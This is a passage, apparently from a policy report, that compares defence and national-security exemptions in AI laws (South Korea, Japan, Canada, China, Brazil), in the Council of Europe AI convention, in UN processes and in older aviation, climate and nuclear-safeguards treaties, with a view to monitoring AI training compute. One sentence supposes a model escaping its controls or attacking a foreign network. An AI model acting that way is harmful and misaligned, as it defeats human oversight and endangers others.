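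South Korea's compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The other criteria include the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A model that designed submarine hulls might fall outside the duty even without a defence exemption, because it would have little effect on anyone's rights.

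The human rights commission wanted to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the figure the EU uses. It argued that no AI in South Korea had reached 10^26. If so, the duty would at first have applied only to models from abroad. Article 4(1) allows this because it extends the Act to activities abroad that affect the South Korean market or users.

South Korea requires some foreign companies without an office there to appoint a local representative, including those that averaged at least one million daily users in the country over the last three months of the previous year. The representative's tasks include submitting the results of safety measures. An American developer could therefore have to give a South Korean ministry a risk assessment of a very large model. This is a modest precedent for a treaty, since the assessment covers the model's risks but not the location of the chips.

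Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate a suspected breach of the compute-based duty by visiting a business, examining its records and demanding data. These are some of the powers a treaty inspectorate would need, but the ministry can use them only when it suspects a breach, not for routine chip counts. It is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), which would be negligible to the owner of a large cluster, so an order to stop the breach would matter more.

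The Act does not exempt the government as a whole, which makes it a partial exception to the usual pattern. Its definition of an "AI business operator" includes government agencies that do business related to the AI industry, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads the Act as applying to public bodies that develop, provide or use AI in a business-related context. The defence ministry could therefore have duties to a civilian ministry if it supplied a logistics model to civilian ports. If it trained a model for its own analysts, it could argue that it was not doing business, and so might not need the exemption.

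Article 25 provides for financial and administrative support for AI data centres, but none of the amended Act's article titles suggests a register of data centres or chips (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

### Japan

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案要綱*, gives the bill's purpose as promoting the development and use of AI through a basic plan and a strategy headquarters. It describes AI as a foundation for Japan's economic and social development.

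The Act has no clause that excludes defence, but it imposes very few obligations that such a clause could lift. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* shows that the Act does not sort AI by risk, prohibit any use or impose any penalty. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, but the only sanction is bad publicity. Neither a company nor the defence ministry would have to report running the example cluster.

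Governments tend to write exemptions when a law imposes duties that their security agencies would find inconvenient, so the lack of an exemption in Japan's law is not evidence that Japan would open military computing to others. Counting exemptions alone would make Japan look more open than South Korea, although South Korea demands far more information from large developers.

The Act does address security in Article 3, which describes AI as important for both national security and the economy, and treats this as a reason for Japan to keep its own research capacity. The prime minister leads the strategy headquarters, the government's central AI body, and the other ministers, including the defence minister, belong to it. The headquarters can ask ministries for documents and other cooperation. This allows it to ask about the defence ministry's AI work, but the request would come from the defence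 minister's cabinet colleagues.

Article 12 directs the government to develop shared infrastructure, including large-scale computing. The operator would know how much capacity each user had booked, as the operators of Europe's public supercomputers do.

In June 2025 Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines for the responsible use of AI in the research and development of military equipment. The ministry sorts projects by risk and reviews the riskier ones for legal and policy problems. By publishing the guidelines, it disclosed more about how it intends to supervise its projects than many defence ministries do. However, the guidelines give no outside body the right to check compliance, and they cover weapons and equipment, not the size of training runs.

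### Canada

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy and digital policy. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. The Act's national-security exclusion is still useful as the clearest entity-based model among these five countries.

Section 3 had two parts. The first excluded federal government institutions altogether, including the defence department. The second excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of:

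- the Minister of National Defence
- the Director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service
- the Chief of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals-intelligence agency
- any other head of a federal or provincial department or agency whom the cabinet named by regulation.

The words "direction or control" extended the exclusion to private contractors. If the defence minister had directed a company's training run, the run would have been outside the Act even if the company owned the chips. The Act would still have covered a company that developed military software at its own expense, hoping to sell it to the army.

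The exemption would have applied whatever the system did, so even a payroll program under the minister's control would have been exempt. By contrast, under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act would cover ordinary payroll software in a defence ministry if it belonged to a regulated class. An exemption based on who controls a project is easier to apply, because an official can usually establish that without reading classified documents about the project's purpose, but it also exempts more than secrecy requires.

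The cabinet could add names, so the exemption could grow without a new vote in Parliament. India's 2023 data-protection law similarly allows the central government to exempt state bodies by notification on grounds such as the security of the state. In both cases the government must still name the body or its head, so the public can learn who is exempt but not what they are doing.

The bill's main duties concerned high-impact systems in interprovincial or international trade, and included assessing and reducing the risk of harm or biased output. It had no compute threshold and would not have required companies to declare clusters, so even if Parliament had passed it without section 3, the government would have learned little about where military chips were.

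### China

China has no general AI law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023, and Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures do not cover companies, universities or other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

This exemption follows from the scope of the measures, which cover only services offered to the public. The article does not mention the armed forces, but the measures do not apply to a model that the People's Liberation Army trains for its own staff, or to a bank's internal chatbot, because neither is a public service. The drafters left out all internal use, so the limit provides little evidence about how they see military AI in particular.

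A company that offers a service to the public may have to pass a security assessment and file information about its algorithms with the authorities. This duty depends on whether the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, not on how much compute its developer used. Under Article 19, regulators can ask for details such as the source, scale and type of the training data and how the algorithm works, but the article does not mention chips.

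Article 54 of China's 2021 Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to separate rules made by the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Under Article 53, the secrecy law governs data containing state secrets. China's Cybersecurity Law similarly makes the Commission responsible for rules on military networks.

These clauses divide authority between institutions without freeing the armed forces from all rules. Article 54 requires the Commission to make its rules in accordance with the Data Security Law. But the clauses leave civilian regulators without a clear role. An official at the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates internet services, could question a company about the data behind its chatbot, but Article 54 gives that official no power over the army's training data.

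China does not publish the information that would matter most for a treaty, such as an inventory of its armed forces' AI chips or any procedure for approving large military training runs. It is also not publicly known whether the Central Military Commission has set internal limits on such runs or requires units to report them. Outsiders face similar uncertainty about American national-security AI because the annex covering it is classified, although the memorandum that ordered the annex is public.

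### Brazil

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338, a general law on AI, in December 2024. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, began examining it in 2025 but had not voted on it by the end of that year. The Chamber can change the Senate's text, so its exemptions reflect what one house was willing to accept and are weaker evidence than those in a law in force.

Article 1 excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence. This purpose-based exemption is strict because both the development and the use must be solely for defence. A commercial model that the army adopted later would not obviously qualify, because its developer had not built it solely for defence. The article does not set up an official designation like South Korea's, so the owner would initially judge whether a system is exempt.

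The exclusion is also narrower than the EU AI Act's because, like the one in the Energy Efficiency Directive, it covers defence but not national security as a whole. Other provisions, including restrictions on police use of remote biometric identification, deal with public security.

The Senate's text is also unusual in listing autonomous weapons among the prohibited uses of AI. Armies would be the most likely users of such weapons, yet the exclusion seems to remove exclusively military systems from the whole law, including this prohibition. A court might give the specific prohibition priority over the general exclusion, because the prohibition would otherwise have almost no effect. The law would then bind the armed forces on autonomous weapons. However, the prohibition concerns what a weapon does, so inspectors could not enforce it by counting chips.

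The bill sets special duties for general-purpose AI that poses a systemic risk, but it does not set a FLOP threshold for identifying such AI. The government would therefore not learn about a training run merely because the run was large.

### Independent review of security agencies

None of these five countries' AI laws clearly requires the defence ministry to report its AI computing to a parliament or an independent body. Intelligence oversight laws provide better counter-examples, and they apply to AI even though they were not written for it.

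Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which Parliament created in 2019, may examine any activity of the two intelligence agencies that the lapsed AI bill would have excluded. It may also examine national-security and intelligence work in other departments, including the defence department. The agency has a right to almost all relevant information, however secret, apart from cabinet confidences. Its annual report goes to the prime minister, who must have it presented to Parliament.

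If the Communications Security Establishment trained a model on the example cluster, these reviewers could ask what the model was for, how long the training took and what data it used. Canada thus accepts independent scrutiny of secret computing in principle, even though its government tried to exempt that computing from its AI law. The reviewers' powers are less certain over a defence department cluster used for vehicle maintenance, because that might not count as national-security or intelligence work.

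The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, but its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 regulates some of the data that its intelligence agencies can use to train models. The agencies need a warrant to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, a large collection of data about people who are mostly of no intelligence interest. A minister issues the warrant, and a senior judge has to approve it. These rules apply both to searching the data and to training a model on it. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted more data for machine learning.

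The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the agencies and reports every year. The prime minister must lay the report before Parliament but may remove passages whose publication would harm national security. A treaty could similarly let inspectors see secret material while giving the public an edited report.

Both examples weaken the claim that security agencies will never admit outsiders. But the reviewers belong to the same state as the agencies, and they mainly check whether an agency has obeyed the law and respected people's rights. The examples are better evidence for a treaty in which national inspectors certify military sites than for one in which a rival state's inspectors enter them.

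### The example cluster in five countries

The table assumes that the cluster is located in the country concerned. The South Korea entry uses the "and" reading of Article 4(2), and the entries for Canada and Brazil treat the texts as if they were law.

| Law or bill | Company selling its model | Contractor working only for the defence ministry | Defence ministry | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
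| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Submits a risk assessment if the model also meets the other criteria | Exempt if the decree covers the system | Exempt if the decree covers the system, and perhaps not an AI business operator anyway | 10^26 FLOP |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | General duty to cooperate | General duty to cooperate | No duty to report | None |
| Canada's AI and Data Act (lapsed) | Covered if the system is high-impact | Exempt if the minister directs or controls the work | Exempt | None |
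| China's generative-AI measures | May have to file and pass an assessment for a public service | Outside the measures | Outside the measures | None |
| Brazil's Bill 2338 (Senate text) | Covered | Exempt if the system serves only defence | Exempt if the system serves only defence | None |

Only South Korea's law refers to an amount of computation. Its threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which the company's run would exceed. Operators of systems above the threshold must manage and report risks, but exceeding it does not oblige a company to announce a run before the run starts.

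The contractor's legal position depends on different facts in each country. In South Korea, it would need to know whether the decree covered its system. In Canada, it would have needed evidence that the minister directed the work, such as the terms of its contract. In Brazil, it would have to show that the model was developed and used only for defence, so a later sale to a hospital group would end the exemption. In China, the same sale might not affect its position under the generative-AI measures if the hospitals used the model internally and did not offer it to the public.

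## AI agreements made so far: the Council of Europe convention, UN bodies and the US–China dialogue

Several existing AI agreements provide a first direct test of whether governments carry their domestic exemptions into international commitments. The most developed is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024) adopted it on 17 May 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, including all 27 EU states, but is separate from the EU.

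The convention exempts both national security and defence, as one would expect from domestic law. But the two exemptions have different origins, and the United States argued against one of them.

### The exemptions in Article 3

Article 3(1) requires each party to apply the convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party must address the risks but may choose its own measures. The rest of the article exempts three kinds of activity.

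| Paragraph | Exempt activity | Limits on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 3(2) | Activities related to protecting national-security interests | They must comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions |
| 3(3) | Research and development on systems not yet available for use | It does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
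| 3(4) | Matters relating to national defence | None in the paragraph |

The national-security exemption is optional. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to national-security activities, so Norway, for example, could choose to apply it to its intelligence service. Defence is outside the convention altogether, so a party that wanted to hold its army to the same principles would have to do so under its own law.

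Along with the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report giving the reasons for each clause. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but the European Court of Human Rights could consult it, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study of the negotiations written for the EU-focused research project ENSURED.

According to the explanatory report, the national-security exemption applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity, so it can cover a contractor. It applies only as far as the activity relates to national security. The convention therefore still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. It also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, unless national-security interests are at stake. The exemption is based on purpose, like the EU AI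 Act's. The convention lacks the Act's word "exclusively", but it would divide a mixed system in a similar way.

The drafters copied the convention's defence exemption from the Statute, the Council of Europe's founding treaty, which places national defence outside the organisation's remit. The explanatory report adds that other international law still covers military AI.

The security services remain bound mainly by human-rights law. Under the treaties that the explanatory report lists, a security measure that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of those rights. It must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society where the treaty requires this. None of these conditions would make an agency disclose its chips, and neither would European data-protection law.

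In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human-rights organisation, criticise the national-security exemption as too broad. They contrast it with the approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which usually examines whether a particular restriction is necessary and proportionate. They also argue that human-rights law plainly applies to defence, since the European Convention on Human Rights has a provision allowing states to depart from some of its duties in wartime.

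### What the convention would reveal about a training run

The research exemption in Article 3(3) affects compute monitoring more than either security clause does. In the example cluster, the model is not available for use during its 90 days of training, so the convention would not cover the run, even for the company, unless tests during that time could interfere with people's rights.

According to the explanatory report, a system that results from such research should comply with the convention once it becomes available, including in its design and development. If the company operated in a country that applied the convention's principles to private firms, it might then have to account for some of its choices during training. The contractor and the ministry could still rely on the defence exemption. Even if negotiators deleted both security clauses, other states would receive no notice of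 the training run.

The convention also has no inspection system. Under Article 24, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. It must describe what it has done to apply Article 3(1), so its reports do not need to cover exempt activities. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but the articles that establish it do not let it enter a data centre or demand an operator's records. Hoxtell notes that the convention leaves supervision largely to national bodies.

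The convention is therefore a limited test of what governments would accept in other AI treaties. The governments that wanted a national-security exemption refused to let a treaty set standards for their security agencies, but nobody had asked them to admit foreign inspectors or count their chips. They might object even more to inspections, but they might also accept a narrow count of hardware more readily than rules on how their agencies treat people.

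### Who asked for which exemption

Eleven states outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations as observers, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks. Civil society and industry representatives attended the plenary meetings, but governments kept them out of the drafting group, whose documents were classified.

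Hoxtell's account of the national-security dispute relies largely on four interviews with a government participant in the talks, a Commission representative, a civil-society representative and a member of the negotiating committee's bureau. The interviewees may have presented their own sides favourably, and no public record of the drafting sessions is available to check their accounts against.

According to Hoxtell, the Commission at first did not know what position to take on national security, because EU governments were still arguing about the same question in the AI Act. The Commission slowed the talks until those governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, which did not allow it to bring national security into the treaty.

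Under President Biden, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national-security uses. American officials expected the treaty to be open to any government, and they reasoned that a country that disrespected human rights, such as China, could not join if joining meant accepting limits on its security services. They also thought that states that respected human rights should not exempt themselves. The United States gave way when it became clear that the EU and some other states could not change their position.

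The American position counts against simply predicting what a country will seek in a treaty from its domestic law. Biden's executive order on AI left the security agencies to separate rules, yet Washington opposed the exemption in the convention. One explanation is that a treaty of general principles would have constrained the United States little. The administration was willing to limit its own security agencies, and did so in NSM-25 a few weeks after signing the convention. American officials also hoped to keep rivals out of the convention. Neither reason would apply to a treaty that let foreign inspectors visit American sites and needed China as a member to be useful.

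The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, while the United States would accept binding rules only for the public sector and firms acting on its behalf. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position, and Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that Israel did too. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always thought the treaty should cover private actors. The compromise was to let each party declare how it would deal with private actors.

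Hoxtell attributes the American position partly to the administration's limited legal powers, since Congress had not agreed on general regulation of AI companies. The EU could easily accept rules for companies because the AI Act would impose them anyway. Each side resisted commitments that went beyond its own law, the EU on national security and the US on private companies. This supports the broader inference that governments avoid treaty duties they have not already accepted at home.

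The drafts also changed on research. The preamble in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) refers to rules for the "design, development, use and decommissioning" of AI systems, and the same words appear in the December 2023 draft in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The final preamble refers to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, which is meant to cover the same stages, according to the explanatory report. The research exemption, not this rewording, narrowed the treaty. Babická and Giacomin contrast the exemption with the original version, which expressly applied to design and development.

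### Whether the EU exported its own exemption

Two accounts credit the EU with considerable influence. Babická and Giacomin write that the Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, to match the AI Act. Hoxtell reports that the Commission insisted on following the AI Act's approach.

This influence probably made little difference to the defence exclusion. The Council of Europe's Statute already excluded defence, so any AI treaty negotiated there would probably have excluded it too. The European Commission (2025) attributes the exclusion to the Statute in its memorandum on joining the convention. Because the clause reflects a limit on the organisation that long predates any proposal to monitor compute, it is weak evidence of what governments think of military AI.

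The Statute does not exclude national security, and the European Court of Human Rights regularly hears cases about it. States that wanted it outside the convention therefore had to ask for an exemption, and the EU's refusal to change its position was one reason they got it. But Hoxtell does not name the other states that held this position, so it is unclear whether the exemption would have survived without the EU.

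The EU seems to have brought a shared position to the treaty talks more than a finished clause. When its governments authorised the talks in November 2022, they had not yet agreed the AI Act's final text with the European Parliament, but they were about to add a national-security exemption to their negotiating position on it. The same governments were therefore behind both exemptions, and they used the same argument, that national security is a matter for the member states. This means the AI Act and the convention are not independent evidence of which exemptions states would accept.

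### The EU's silence in the Conference of the Parties

When the EU prepared to join the convention, it extended the exemption to what its representatives could discuss. Under a recital in the Commission's proposal of June 2025, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265* (2025), the Commission "should refrain from discussing or taking any position" in the Conference of the Parties on AI activities that protect national security. EU governments kept this wording in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), which they sent to the European Parliament that July.

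Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The governments adopted the decision the next month. The official record of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 of 21 April 2026* (2026) cites the July 2025 text as its source document, so the instruction appears to remain in the adopted decision. As a recital, it guides the Commission but does not bind it as an article would.

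The recital has more effect than its wording suggests because another recital provides that only the EU, not its member states, should become a party. Each member state may send a representative to meetings, but as part of the EU's delegation. If another party raised the French intelligence services' use of AI, the Commission would be expected not to discuss it, and France would not itself be a party. The convention does not require the Commission to stay silent. Its parties may consult on how to interpret and apply it, which could include how far the national-security exemption extends.

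This is weaker evidence of secrecy than it appears, because the Commission has no authority over the member states' national security. Under a similar instruction for a compute treaty, the EU could speak for commercial data centres but not for defence ministries' clusters. Member states would have to join the treaty themselves for it to cover their military chips. The decision leaves room for this by calling for a fresh assessment of how powers divide between the EU and its members for any future AI agreement, and by stressing that both should be able to play a direct role.

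### Signatures and ratification

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). In June, the Council of Europe (2026) reported that Albania had become the 21st signatory. On 23 October, the Dutch government's treaty database still listed no other ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), and the convention had not entered into force.

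The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and its member states do not plan to join the convention separately. The three would therefore have to come from other members, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom, all of which have signed.

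Five countries outside Europe have signed the convention: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China has not signed and did not take part in the talks. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify it under President Trump. The convention is therefore some evidence of what European governments would accept, but very little evidence of what the two countries with the most advanced AI industries would accept.

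The declarations filed so far concern either private companies or the territory where the convention applies. The EU will apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act, and Norway will also apply them directly. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The database records no declaration applying the convention to a party's security services, although Article 3(2) would allow one.

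### The United Nations

The UN handles civilian and military AI in separate processes. In March 2024, the General Assembly passed its first general resolution on AI, 78/265, which the United States had led in drafting. It covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain", as does a resolution on capacity-building that China led a few months later. Both countries thus accepted a civilian scope for UN work on AI.

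Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 created two bodies, also limited to the non-military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Its yearly report summarises existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other participants, with its first session planned for Geneva in July 2026.

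The term "non-military" excludes less than the Council of Europe's exemptions do. It excludes the armed forces but, read literally, not a civilian intelligence agency or the police. The panel can also study a general-purpose model that an army uses, as long as it studies the model as a civilian technology. The resolution does not define the boundary, so a government could still object that a question about its intelligence agencies is a military one.

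The exemption has little practical effect on the panel, because the panel assesses research and cannot demand information from anyone. A company could refuse to tell it about a 90-day training run just as a defence ministry could. In February 2026 the United States opposed the panel's appointment even though its work was purely civilian, so a military exemption was not enough to win American support for a UN body on AI.

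The UN handles military AI separately, through the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The Netherlands and South Korea led resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. A resolution a year later provided for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026. Neither resolution binds states or requires armed forces to declare chips or training runs.

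South Korea's AI Basic Act exempts defence AI, but given the country's role in the military track, its government evidently did not think the exemption should keep military AI off the international agenda. The Netherlands is in a similar position under the EU AI Act. Some exemptions may therefore mean that a government wants to discuss military questions in a different forum, rather than not at all. But discussion is much easier to accept than inspection, and the military track has not yet tested whether either government would agree to inspection.

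Separate forums would create a practical problem for a compute treaty, because civilian and military models run on the same chips. If one body monitored company data centres and another dealt with armed forces, each would need to know when a cluster moved between civilian and military use. In the example, a company could finish a run and lease all 120,000 chips to its defence ministry the next day. Neither of the UN's two current processes is responsible for recording that change.

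Hoxtell doubts that UN efforts will produce meaningful regulation soon, because UN members have a wider range of political systems and values than the states that negotiated the Council of Europe convention. Even those largely like-minded states had to make large compromises. But the UN includes China, which any agreement on frontier training would need.

### The US–China dialogue

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint political statement covered only one military use and gave neither country a way to check the other. The United States had already set the same limit for itself a month earlier, in the framework that accompanied NSM-25.

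On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange was due by November.

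As reported, the incident channel and the dialogue include no exemption for military AI, but they also create no duties from which a government would need to exempt its armed forces. Either government could choose to use the channel to warn the other about a military system. The announcement does not commit them to declare military systems, and it does not provide for inspections of computing hardware.

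The incident channel would also be of limited use for monitoring training. A government might use it after a model escaped its controls or attacked a foreign network, when the other side already had reason to ask questions. Under a compute treaty, governments would need information earlier, while the chips were running and before anything had visibly gone wrong. If the example cluster were in Virginia or outside Beijing, the September announcement would not oblige either government to tell the other about the 90-day run, whether the chips belonged to a company, a contractor or the defence ministry.

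## Older treaties that exempted or inspected military sites

No AI agreement so far calls for governments to open computing sites to inspection, so these agreements cannot show how governments would respond. Older treaties on aviation, climate, nuclear energy and weapons provide better evidence. Some exempted the armed forces, while others brought foreign inspectors onto military bases. National laws in these fields often exempted the armed forces too, so it is possible to check whether domestic exemptions predicted treaty exemptions.

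### State aircraft under the Chicago Convention

The Chicago Convention of 1944 sets the common rules for international civil aviation. Under Article 3 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948), it applies only to civil aircraft and excludes "state aircraft", which include aircraft used in military, customs and police services.

ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), by the staff of the UN's aviation agency, concluded that an aircraft's use determines whether it is an exempt state aircraft. Its owner, registration and markings matter only as evidence of that use, so an ordinary airliner could become a state aircraft for a single flight. An international pilots' federation asked the agency three times between 1986 and 1992 to clarify the rule. Fifty years after the convention, the staff still found no generally accepted definition of a state aircraft.

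The exemption also takes rights away from state aircraft. A civil aircraft on a non-scheduled flight may cross another country and stop there to refuel without that country's permission, but a state aircraft needs it. Armed forces therefore have a reason not to claim the exemption for every flight. The EU AI Act's military exclusion gives them no such reason.

Before the Chicago Convention, the Paris Convention of 1919 had already separated military, customs and police aircraft from the rest. In 1944 the United States proposed a treaty for civil aircraft only, and a drafting committee turned that proposal into most of Article 3 of the Chicago Convention. According to ICAO, no official record explains why the committee chose this wording. Several later treaties, including those on hijacking and sabotage, used nearly the same exclusion.

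Treaty exemptions may sometimes have shaped domestic ones, rather than the reverse. An Australian statute that refers to the Chicago Convention used the treaty's three categories to define foreign state aircraft, but its definition of Australia's own state aircraft covered only those of the Defence Force (Australian Government, 1960).

In the 1920s, the Allies faced a problem closer to that of telling military from civilian compute. The peace treaty with Germany banned German military aviation, so they needed to tell military aircraft from civil ones. Three expert committees separately concluded that any way of preventing the conversion of civil aircraft to military use would harm civil aviation. The Allied governments insisted on a test anyway, and in 1922 they received the "Nine Rules", based on features such as engine size, speed and load. Many civil aircraft soon met the criteria for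 military ones, and governments abandoned the rules. A FLOP threshold meant to separate military from civilian training would probably fail in the same way.

### Military emissions under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set limits on the greenhouse-gas emissions of industrialised countries. The US Department of Defense had worried that these limits would restrict its operations. In October 1997, the American delegation asked other governments to consider "some kind of national security or national emergency provision", according to a statement published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents.

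The administration was divided. An internal memo from that November, National Security Archive's *Climate Treaty* (1997), records that the Pentagon had asked for a blanket exemption for all military operations and training. No other agency or White House office supported it. The State Department was reluctant to seek any exemption at Kyoto, and some White House officials thought that trying and failing would cost more politically than not trying. The Pentagon then offered to accept a package of smaller measures:

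- an exemption for military "bunker fuels", the fuels used in international shipping and aviation
- the counting of emissions from American bases overseas as American emissions
- an exemption for multilateral operations, which the Pentagon wanted to include all overseas training
- a promise that the administration would support an exemption for operations and training in any domestic climate programme.

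State Department staff suggested that if the United States did seek an exemption, it should ask for a separate decision by the parties rather than a clause in the protocol. A decision would attract less attention and could wait until the end of the meeting.

The Kyoto conference adopted a decision of this kind, published by the UN's climate body (UNFCCC 1997). It provides for states to report emissions from fuel sold for international transport, whether civilian or military, separately from their national totals. They must also report emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter separately. Emissions from other operations count towards the total of at least one of the countries involved. An American tank exercise in Texas would therefore have counted towards the American total.

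The exemption was narrower than commonly believed. Burkely Hermann, quoted in the blog Environment, Law, and History (2022), concluded from the archive's documents that the exemptions were not as wide as the Pentagon had wanted. They also did not make the exempt emissions secret, because the decision still called for reporting them separately.

The domestic exemption came after the treaty exemption. In November 1997, the memo described support for a domestic exemption as "obviously, not current administration policy". The following March, Steinberg, Stern and colleagues (1998) advised President Clinton in *Climate Change/Military* to oppose emissions limits on military operations and training at home. They argued that this would carry forward the spirit of the Kyoto agreement. They also noted that these activities produced only 0.8% of American carbon emissions, so exempting them would barely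 affect the national target.

*U.S. Exempts Military from Kyoto Treaty* (Knight, 1998) reported in May 1998 that the House of Representatives had voted to protect the armed forces from the Kyoto Protocol. That October, Congress made this law as section 1232 of the annual defence act. Under the section, no provision of the protocol may restrict the training or operations of the US armed forces, or limit the equipment they buy. A later law can override it only by referring to it specifically.

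The protocol did not allow reservations, which let a state accept a treaty except for certain provisions. Section 1232 would have had an effect similar to a reservation inside the United States. The United States signed the protocol on 12 November 1998, a few weeks after the section became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*. But the United States never ratified it, so there was no binding treaty duty for the section to narrow.

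The exemption also did not carry over to the next climate treaty. Roll Call's *U.S. Military and Its Carbon Exemption* (2015) quotes a report that the Paris Agreement has no automatic exemption for armed forces, although it does not require countries to cut military emissions.

Kyoto is therefore weak evidence that a domestic exemption predicts a treaty exemption. Both exemptions arose because the same department wanted to avoid limits on its operations, and the treaty exemption came first. Other countries also gave up little by agreeing, because the exemption covered a small share of emissions. In a compute treaty, the exempt share could be much larger, because a single ministry could own one of the world's largest clusters.

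### Military uses in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its older agreements, set out in *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), inspectors checked that particular facilities and materials did not "further any military purpose".

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The IAEA document *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for their safeguards agreements. These agreements cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but only to verify that the state does not divert it to nuclear explosives. A submarine reactor is military but is not an explosive device, so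 the NPT does not prohibit it.

Paragraph 14 of the model agreement sets out what happens when a state wants to use safeguarded material for such a purpose:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that it has not promised to keep the material in peaceful use and that it will not use the material for explosives.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
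3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA has to agree to matters such as the arrangement's timing and reporting, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. It therefore knows how much material the state has withdrawn but not what the state is doing with it. No state had used the procedure when Australia and Brazil began talks with the IAEA about nuclear submarines in the early 2020s, so nobody knows how well it would work.

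A similar rule could apply to the example cluster. A ministry that took 120,000 registered chips for a military project would have to declare the number, agree on how long they would be outside monitoring, and return them to the register afterwards. The rule would suit chips less well than submarine fuel. Running a submarine reactor is a different activity from building a bomb, but the ministry could use the exempt chips for the same activity that the treaty limits, such as a training run of 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

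A state cannot exempt a site from IAEA inspection just by calling it military. In 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for access to two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, claiming that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. The IAEA's board rejected this claim and found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. The inspectors still did not get access, but other states learned from the finding that North Korea had refused.

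### The American exclusion from safeguards

The NPT does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards. Countries such as West Germany complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not America's. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American facilities to the IAEA, except those of direct national-security significance. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980.

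Under the agreement, the United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The United States leaves out facilities associated with "activities with direct national security significance" and may later remove a facility from the list. The IAEA has inspected only a small proportion of the listed sites.

Under an additional protocol, in force since 2009, the United States provides more information and access. But the protocol also extended the exclusion to any location or information associated with the protected activities. At a sensitive site, the United States can refuse access or allow a limited visit.

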